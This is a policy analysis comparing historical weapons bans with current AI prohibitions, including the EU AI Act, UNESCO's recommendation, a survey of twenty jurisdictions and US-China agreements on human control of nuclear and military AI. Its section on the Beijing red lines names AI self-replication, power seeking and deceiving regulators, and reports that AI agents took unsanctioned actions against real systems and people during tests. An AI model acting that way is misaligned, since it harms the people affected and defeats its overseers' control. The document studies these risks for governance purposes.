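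The ban on blinding lasers is less simple than "no gas", because whether a laser is "specifically designed" to blind depends on its makers' intent, which other states cannot see. This made the American rifle laser a hard case. Scharre and Lamberth still think that wording based on intent suits new weapons, because technical details go out of date. In 1899, for example, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in some of its early gas attacks in the First World War, Germany released the gas from canisters, which the ban did not mention.

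### How the limits on submarines and bombing broke down

The law on attacking merchant ships was fairly clear when the First World War began. A warship had to give warning and get the crew to safety before sinking the ship. A surface ship could do this, but a submarine would struggle to, because it depends on surprise, is easy to ram or shell once it surfaces, and has no room for another ship's crew.

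German submarines mostly followed the rules at first. But Britain had armed its merchant ships. It publicly described the guns as defensive while telling captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, which made it dangerous for a submarine to surface and give the required warning. In February 1915, in response to a British blockade, Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than a thousand people. Germany then limited its submarine attacks on and off until January 1917, when it abandoned the limits.

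After the war Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines, but France and others objected that the problem was how navies used them. The naval powers instead restated the old rules in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to observe them, but within weeks Germany was making exceptions. Hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

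The main trouble with the law on submarine warfare was that a submarine gave up its only advantage by obeying it. Vagueness was a lesser problem, since both sides knew what the law required.

Restraint on bombing cities failed in another way. In the first year of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided deliberate attacks on each other's civilians because each feared retaliation. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and the restraint ended. Each government believed it was retaliating. Scharre and Lamberth note that neither had decided that bombing cities was now in its interest.

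A limit on which targets may be bombed is easily broken by accident. Suppose each bombing mission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a forbidden target by mistake. The chance of completing 1,000 missions without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. After 5,000 missions it is below 0.01. A ban on gas did not carry this risk, because leaders could keep the gas in depots, and an aircraft with no gas on board could not drop it on a city through a navigation error.

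| Limit | How forces complied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Issued other bullets | Mostly held |
| Gas, 1925 | Left it in storage | Mostly held on the battlefield in the Second World War |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Did not field them | Has held |
| Large warships, 1922 | Built fewer | Held for 14 years |
| Bombing of undefended cities, 1907 | Crews chose and hit permitted targets | Collapsed |
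| Submarine attacks, 1930 and 1936 | Captains gave warning and saved crews | Collapsed |
| Landmines, 1980 | Soldiers marked or recorded minefields and kept them away from towns | Mostly ignored |

This comparison suggests distinguishing bans by whether a government can comply by deciding once what to build or issue. Governments could do so in the cases that lasted. In those that collapsed, crews and soldiers had to comply again in every operation, using the same weapon that they were allowed to use on other targets. The distinction between complete and partial bans seems less useful because it depends on how one describes the thing banned. The blinding laser protocol is a complete ban on blinding lasers but a very partial ban on military lasers. A rule against bombing cities would likewise be complete if its subject were the bombing of cities.

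### Whether the weapons were simply not worth much

Bans may also have held because nobody much wanted the weapon. Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on using crossbows against Christians was clear, but even rulers who disliked the weapon hurried to recruit crossbowmen. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that rely on them have not given them up. Scharre and Lamberth largely concede this point, writing that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. The two earlier studies they build on, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, also treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

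Low military value does not explain every case. The threat of gas alone makes enemy troops fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. Expanding bullets stop a person better than ordinary ones, which is why many police forces use them, but armies generally do not. The strongest counterexample is the bombing of cities, which did little to win the war and which people everywhere detested. Under the low-value theory, countries should have found it easy to refrain, but they did not.

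Even that comparison is imperfect, because although bombing cities was of little use, bombers were so useful that no air force would readily have given them up. States write partial limits for weapons they want to keep using, and they accept complete bans mostly on weapons they can do without. A weapon's value therefore influences both the form of the rule and how likely it is to last. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on military aircraft might have lasted where the limits on bombing did not. But states would first have had to accept such a ban, and their refusal to ban submarines in 1922 suggests that they would not have.

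Gas allows a closer approximation to a controlled comparison, since states banned much the same weapon twice. The 1899 ban, which covered only projectiles, failed in the First World War, while the 1925 ban on all use in war mostly held in the Second. But by 1925 people had seen what gas did, and in the Second World War the main powers could retaliate with gas if attacked with it. Schelling doubted that the 1925 treaty by itself explained the restraint. He thought it gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, under threat of retaliation. Germany used gas extensively in that war, but not against powers that could retaliate in kind, and the Syrian government later gassed its own people without fear of retaliation.

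The mine ban shows that countries may leave a simple prohibition when the weapon becomes more useful to them. By 2022, 164 countries had joined the treaty, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Finland and Ukraine suggested that they might leave, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would. The treaty was still as simple as it had been in 1997, but countries on Russia's border now had more use for mines.

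The cases therefore support premise 4 only for weapons of modest or uncertain value. A clear ban can keep states from drifting into using such weapons out of suspicion or by accident. No case in the review shows that a ban's simplicity restrained major rivals for long when they thought the weapon would decide a war.

### When the people bound by a ban are not governments

The cases so far concern armies, which can retaliate against each other. Many prohibitions, including some proposed for AI, would also have to bind private people. Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, studied how practices such as piracy, slavery and drug trafficking became crimes almost everywhere. He found that states create these prohibitions mainly because one country's police cannot deal with cross-border criminals alone, and because people feel strongly that the practice is wrong, whether from religion,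 compassion, fear or prejudice.

The process usually begins with a practice that most societies accept and governments often take part in. Campaigners, clergy and legal scholars then redefine it as an evil and later press every state to outlaw it. If they succeed, criminal laws and treaties follow. In a passage quoted in *Nadelman* (2008), a reader's notes on the article, Nadelmann writes that in some cases the practice eventually survives only on a small scale in obscure places. He adds that norms that spread this way typically copy the criminal law of the most powerful states.

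Whether a prohibition reaches that last stage depends on commitment and money, but also on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement. Piracy is vulnerable because pirates need a ship and somewhere to land. Drugs are easy to hide and have willing buyers, so trafficking persists well beyond obscure places even though it is illegal nearly everywhere. The ban on trafficking is clear enough that its failure has little to do with complexity.

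A ban on using AI to make sexual images of children is also clear, but anyone with a suitable model and a computer can break it in private. Fear of retaliation will not deter these people, so police have to find them or companies have to make the models harder to misuse.

### One model for permitted and forbidden uses

Unlike gas or lasers, AI is a general-purpose technology. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and they think a "no AI" rule in war would be like a promise in the 1890s to fight without industry. It would have been unclear whether that promise covered a civilian railway that carried troops. But states did limit particular products of industry, and Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states may also be able to limit particular military uses of AI.

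Permitted and forbidden uses of AI may not be separate products. The same model can find flaws in a company's software so that engineers can repair them, or so that an attacker can break in. A government can leave gas in a depot, but it cannot lock away a model's forbidden uses and keep the permitted ones. Its forces would have to comply every time they used the model, as submarine captains had to. Banning the whole model would make compliance a single decision again, but the government would give up much more because it would lose the permitted uses too.

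Checking whether rivals comply is also harder. A guided missile with advanced software can look the same as one without it, and a state could pass an inspection and update the software after the inspectors left. The problem affects even the example that makes premise 4 look strongest, a ban on AI control of nuclear launch. That ban is clear and needs no numerical threshold, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that an adversary probably could not observe what part AI plays in nuclear command, so neither side may have much reason to believe that the other is complying.

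One proposed remedy is to regulate something visible instead of the software. American and Soviet negotiators took a similar approach when they banned whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads, because satellites and inspectors could not easily tell which missiles were nuclear-armed. Governments that feared swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, however much AI they contain. Such a ban would be simple and fairly easy to check, but it would also prohibit human-piloted drones, which armies now use in great numbers.

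## What AI rules in force already prohibit

Prohibitions on civilian AI should be easier to verify than limits on military AI. Even if a government cannot inspect a rival's military software, it can inspect the software of companies at home, demand their documents, visit their offices and fine them. Governments have put a number of these prohibitions in writing, but the most widely accepted texts are not binding, and few countries have rules that are.

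### One sentence that 193 states accepted

The most widely agreed rule is a sentence in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites this as a prohibition that all 193 members have adopted. That makes it sound firmer than it is, because the sentence uses "should" and the preamble recommends that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis".

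It is also unclear how strict the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance is. It opens with "In particular" and ends a paragraph on proportionality, under which any AI method should suit a legitimate aim and respect human rights. A government could therefore read it as a flat ban or as an example of what usually fails the proportionality test. Because the sentence defines neither practice, a government could also decide that its own programme is neither. The rule against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI is looser still, because it holds only "as a rule".

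UNESCO accused no one of either practice. Its lead spokeswoman for the text, Gabriela Ramos, called the technologies invasive but named no country or company, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. This probably made the sentence easier to accept, since each government could think it was about someone else.

Few signatories seem to have turned the sentence into law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, searched laws, official guidance and bills and found twelve prohibitions on surveillance, eight of them in the EU's AI Act. The search excluded national security, where governments do much of their surveillance, and laws with no link to general-purpose AI, so it will have missed some prohibitions. A state can also follow the Recommendation without legislating,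 but its residents then have no rule to invoke in court.

### What Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, leaves most AI systems unregulated and sets requirements for those it classes as high-risk, such as systems for recruiting staff. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, which had eight entries until an amendment added two more in 2026. The Act also binds companies based outside the EU if they put AI systems on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows.

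| Practice | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Banned only if it distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same conditions |
| Social scoring, by authorities or companies | Banned only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate |
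| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Banned only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Banned only if the scraping is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses allowed |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Labelling of lawfully acquired data and some police uses allowed |
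| Live biometric identification in public places by police | Allowed in order to find victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Generating realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | Allowed with that person's explicit consent; limits on who is liable |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Lawful police work and safety testing allowed; same limits on who is liable |

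*The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) describes the original bans as red lines, though some fit the term better than others. A company may not scrape faces indiscriminately to build a recognition database, however useful the police would find the database. The ban on social scoring is weaker. It has two alternative tests, and under one of them a score is illegal only if it leads to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. An official can therefore defend a scheme by arguing that the treatment is justified, which is close to the defence that a red line is meant to exclude. The other test prohibits scores that lead to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the conduct, and it does not allow that defence.

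Police can use the exceptions for live identification only if their member state has passed a law allowing them. They must also assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and normally get advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The ban does not cover police searches of recorded footage, which fall under the high-risk rules.

Article 5 has two large gaps. The Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Companies may also still export systems that they may not sell in the EU, which EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, criticises in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). In the earlier model of police surveillance, governments A, B and C banned continuous tracking at home while D went on selling it abroad. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the seller can be a company based in a country with the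 ban.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum under the EU's data protection law is €20 million or 4 per cent, according to NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*. In 2026, legislators lowered the maximum fines for medium-sized companies, except for breaches of Article 5. However, each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, and the ban on live identification applies mainly to the police.

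### The order in which the rules took effect

Because the AI Act contains both prohibitions and positive standards, its timetable offers a rough test of which come first in practice.

| Rules | Original starting date | Starting date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
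| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Two added prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |

The gap between the Act's first prohibitions and its main high-risk requirements was originally 18 months and is now 34. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and member states that were slow to set up supervisory bodies. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it confirmed that standards were available, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates.

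The first eight prohibitions could take effect without technical standards. A company can stop scraping images of faces without a specification, but a company that must make its recruitment system accurate needs to know how accurate it must be and how to measure that. This is a good reason to expect prohibitions to take effect sooner, but it does not show that legislators find them easier to agree on, since the EU adopted the bans and the high-risk rules together in 2024. The amendment is better evidence that bans are easier to agree on, because legislators reopened both parts of the Act, postponed the high-risk requirements and added to the bans. EDRi still thought the outcome weakened the Act and would encourage more industry lobbying.

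A prohibition can also take effect long before authorities are ready to enforce it. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise the Act, according to EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024). The first bans had begun to apply six months earlier, but the rules on fines started only that August. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, says that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no such authority in December 2026 and that appointments in eleven countries were temporary.

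### The bans added in 2026

The two added bans had to address models that have both permitted and forbidden uses. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had briefly let people make sexualized images of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations into AI-generated sexualized images, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

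The legislators stated that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to produce such images, since banning every system capable of it could have outlawed many ordinary image generators. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to produce the material, or if it sells one with which people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without much technical work and has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. A person or organization using a system breaks the rule only by using it with the aim of producing the material, so producing an illegal image by accident does not count.

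The rule for systems intended to produce the material is a genuine prohibition, because the maker of an app for undressing people in photographs can comply by not selling it. For a general image generator, the rule is closer to a positive standard. The company may legally sell the product but has to keep people from misusing it, and the European Parliament and Council suggest many ways to do so, from cleaning the training data to filtering the system's output. The company must also correct the system when people get round the safeguards. The Commission took comments on its draft guidelines on the bans until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Companies therefore had to take adequate measures for at least five weeks before the Commission settled its advice on what the bans require.

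The new ban on intimate images may not cover the picture of Busch. It applies to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual acts, not to partly nude images that show neither. A fake photograph of a politician in an ordinary bikini would therefore probably not breach Article 5, although it might breach other laws.

On the day the bans took effect, a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible. One day is too short to judge enforcement, and the Commission was already asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. But enforcement will probably be hard because these sites, like drug traffickers, have willing customers.

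### A treaty without a list

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which Schwab and colleagues call the only binding international treaty on AI, contains no list of forbidden practices. As Randolph and Rotenberg summarize it, countries are to consider whether they need bans or moratoriums on AI systems that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party makes that assessment for itself, so two countries could both consider live facial recognition and reach opposite conclusions without breaking the treaty. Like the AI Act, the treaty makes an exception for national security.

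The UN General Assembly used a similar formula in a resolution, backed by the United States, that calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". No government is likely to defend such a system. But human rights law already binds states, so the resolution adds little to their duties, and it leaves each state to judge which systems it covers.

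These texts are agreements on a formula, in Sunstein's sense, that leave the hard cases for later. They still have some use, because a campaigner can ask a government that has joined the convention what it considered banning and why it decided against it. But if every party can answer that nothing needed a ban, the parties don't yet have a negative consensus on any particular practice.

### The five lines of the Beijing statement

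All these rules are mainly about how people use AI. Scientists have gone further than governments in naming things that AI systems should not be able to do. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing proposed five red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they are as follows:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
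- Power seeking: no system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
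- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception are capability-based, since they forbid a system to "be able to" do something. Unlike the rest, the line on deception is meant to protect the tests, since a regulator learns nothing from testing a system that can reliably hide its capabilities.

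The words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" can't be applied consistently without a way to measure them, and the scientists wanted researchers to develop one before any system came close to a red line. That point is no longer far off. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Whether any of them showed a capability that crosses the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on what counts as "equivalent harm", and the scientists could not appoint anyone to decide that.

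The scientists' enforcement plan consists largely of positive standards. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. The scientists also asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The list of capabilities they agreed on was more specific than any in the government texts above, but enforcing it depended on a regulatory system that did not exist.

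### A count of prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues asked whether national rules could provide the content for an international agreement on red lines, and concluded that they largely could not.

The study covered twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). They include the EU itself, France, Germany, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for statutes, regulations, guidance, national strategies and bills. They kept 101 texts that either defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or dealt with a danger specific to such systems.

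The researchers copied each relevant provision and classified it by what it required, of whom, and with what legal force. An AI model proposed most of the classifications, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. When a complete search found no rule on a subject, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding.

The totals include laws, guidance, and bills that may never pass. The researchers generally made one record for each section of a text, so a statute with many short sections adds more to the totals than one with a few long sections. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random.

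Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with about a fifth of the bans on capabilities (roughly 5). Ten of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, where most of the AI texts are guidance or strategy documents.

Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Loss of control comes up more often, but nearly three-quarters of those prohibitions are Emirati. The governments that address it share a worry but have ruled out very different things. Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for a working off switch, while Indian guidelines call for human approval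 of critical actions. The EU's code of practice for AI developers includes a commitment not to proceed in certain circumstances.

No prohibition in the collection takes effect at a defined level of capability, and the numerical thresholds that exist in law trigger duties instead. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its developer must then test the model and report serious incidents. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would normally face the EU's extra duties but not the Korean ones. Negotiators who want a numerical red line would have to borrow from positive standards, and these are the two available examples.

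The strictest bans have the weakest provisions for detection, with 27 of 39 absolute prohibitions naming no means of discovering a breach. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to where these bans appear, mostly in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputations. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. Absolute bans can still be enforced, since police can investigate a crime even if the statute names nobody to watch for it. But a private use of AI may leave no victim who knows to complain.

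Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent have no provision for detecting breaches. Only 14 per cent of the rest, or about eight prohibitions, name a monitor other than the party that has to comply. Eleven of the jurisdictions have set up bodies to evaluate AI systems, but no prohibition assigns any of these bodies to watch for breaches.

Prohibitions are more often binding than provisions on testing and verification. The researchers also found 136 of these testing provisions, and only six are binding. Legislatures seem much more willing to pass a binding ban on a use than a binding duty to test. But the pattern depends heavily on a few jurisdictions. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions of all kinds, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own.

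Even jurisdictions that forbid similar things do so in different forms. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore have only absolute bans, generally two or three each, while 90 per cent of the EU's prohibitions are conditional. A treaty written as a list of absolute bans would not fit easily into a system like the EU's, where supervisors apply conditions and exceptions case by case.

### Why the bans follow older law

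The prohibitions concentrate on manipulation, children's safety and human rights. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to older laws in these areas, which already forbade the conduct, identified who must obey and assigned enforcement, so legislators only had to extend them to AI. All of Britain's binding provisions in the collection are in its Online Safety Act and its Crime and Policing Act. Brazil's electoral authority made rules for AI-generated campaign material, and in Singapore the official who runs an election monitors compliance with one of the prohibitions.

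This explanation works less well for weapons. States banned biological and chemical weapons decades ago, so legislators had an older prohibition to extend to AI. The difference may lie in what the older laws forbid. Possessing an abusive image of a child is already a crime in many countries, and a legislature can add images made with AI without changing much else. Weapons law forbids the weapon, and an AI system that explains how to make one is not itself a weapon. A ban on such a system would have to bind its developer before anyone had built or even planned a weapon, which would be a new kind of rule with no existing group of inspectors to apply it.

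A person who uses AI to make nerve gas still breaks the older law against making it. The count excludes such general laws unless they explicitly extend to AI, so the single prohibition on weapons understates how much of the conduct is illegal. The count is a better measure of how little these jurisdictions restrict the AI systems themselves.

The choice of jurisdictions also matters. A country with no frontier developer can regulate the employers, police forces and websites that use AI more easily than it can regulate the foreign company that decides what a model can do, so it will tend to ban uses even if it worries more about capabilities. As a result, national prohibitions match the campaign for red lines rather poorly. Only 43 per cent of them fall under the six subjects on which the Global Call's workshops converged.

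### What the count leaves out

The collection leaves out the United States and China because they host the leading developers. If any government has restricted the capabilities of frontier models, it could well be one of these two, and the count would not include it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Schwab and colleagues describe but do not count, applies to these developers directly. It requires large ones to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Those are positive standards, so a legislature that can regulate frontier developers need not begin with prohibitions.

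The researchers also left out rules on defence and national security. Governments often don't publish such rules, so a search cannot distinguish a secret rule from no rule. Some of the missing prohibitions on weapons and cyberattacks may be among the excluded rules. The omission leaves out autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear launch. Civilian statutes such as the AI Act don't cover these uses, and governments have to negotiate over them with their military rivals.

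## Military rivals on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

In the third week of November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions. That same week in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons argued about whether to negotiate binding rules for weapons that select their own targets. The United States opposed binding rules. This conflicts less with the Shenzhen agreement than it seems to, because a person can order an attack and let a machine choose the targets.

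### One sentence about nuclear launch

American president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping first set a limit on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The agreement was a political statement, with no treaty or inspections to back it.

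The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes this from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, computers and radio links through which leaders learn of an attack and send their orders. An AI system could read the satellite data, report that missiles will land in twelve minutes and recommend a response. A president who accepted the recommendation would still be complying with the statement, even if everything he knew about the attack came from the AI system. Two former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treated the statement as only a starting point. They discussed whether better data would make nuclear war less likely or just make a crisis move faster.

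Both countries appear to be adding AI to these networks. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, surveyed what China, India and the United States are doing. It relied partly on technical journals, news stories and industry reports because the three governments have not made their positions clear.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before meeting Xi in Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The two governments then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Trump told reporters that the United States was not "putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Lonergan calls both the dialogue and the channel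 confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They are not arms control, because they don't restrain either side's AI or include verification.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an agreement on military AI one of the trip's main achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), is vaguer.

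| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | The two countries will hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents | The dialogue can continue, and AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved | The two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control |

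Bessent's statements are not quite consistent. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second.

As Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports, neither government has explained how the understanding would work. At least these points are open:

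- how large an operation has to be to count as major
- whether the human has to approve each strike, approve the overall plan, or only watch with the power to stop it
- whether anyone has to stay involved after the launch
- whether a cyberattack is a military operation
- whether China accepts Bessent's description, since the Xinhua sentence does not mention military operations at all

Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He can hold both positions if he thinks the understanding describes what the American military already does.

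In March 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry about the American military's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI, the issue in its dispute with Anthropic. The ministry's spokesman replied that "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control (China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026)). This vaguer language could in principle cover well beyond major operations, but China would decide which systems are relevant.

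### Two experts on what to add

Shortly before the Washington summit, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which suggests how the two countries could go further. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote it. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

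According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants the US and China to let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might then have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

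Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI that autonomously decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, with further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. This is the right problem to work on, but it is unclear whether anyone can solve it yet. A few months earlier, Jiang had written in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that defining the term would take more research on how armed forces use AI. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the experts in the unofficial dialogue wrote one glossary for each country to help them understand each other's vocabulary.

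Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI reacted to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the reaction for an attack, officials could explain by phone what had happened. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such hotlines work. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, and she thinks nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

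Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, although the incident channel they announced in September resembles the hotline. Bessent had already proposed a notification mechanism to his Chinese counterpart, so the channel may not have come from the experts' proposals. The channel is a positive standard because it requires people to staff it and answer. After agreeing on one red line, then, the two countries found it easier to agree on talking to each other than on further red lines for cyberattacks or nuclear command. This is the opposite of what the case for prohibitions first would predict. But a channel demands little of either government, and that probably matters more here than whether a measure is positive or negative.

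### How they voted at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly addressed nuclear command in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which quotes the sentence from Lima and urges other states to make similar declarations. Mexico proposed the text, and the Assembly adopted it in December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against it.

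These are the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and considers such texts before the full Assembly does.

| Year and subject | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia, India and three others |
| 2024, military AI | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| 2025, military AI | 166 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
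| 2025, AI in nuclear command | 115 | 8 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

China abstained in the 2023 vote on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations, and did not vote against any of these resolutions. The United States supported the 2024 resolution on military AI but opposed its successor a year later. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. Klare sees the vote on nuclear command as consistent with that outlook.

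The resolution on nuclear command cites declarations in favour of human control by four nuclear powers: China, the United States, France and Britain. Three of the four, including France and Britain, voted against it in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. One possible reason is that the resolution demands human control over the whole system of nuclear command and communications, whereas Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use the weapons. But this can't be the whole reason France and Britain opposed it, because their declaration already covers every action critical to informing and carrying out such a decision, which is nearly as broad as what the resolution covers.

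The resolution also urges nuclear powers to publish policies that put human control into practice, and calls that control a stopgap until the world gets rid of nuclear weapons. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes a divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The three Western powers seem willing to declare the limit for themselves but unwilling to let the Assembly demand it and attach duties to it.

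### Talks in Geneva since 2013

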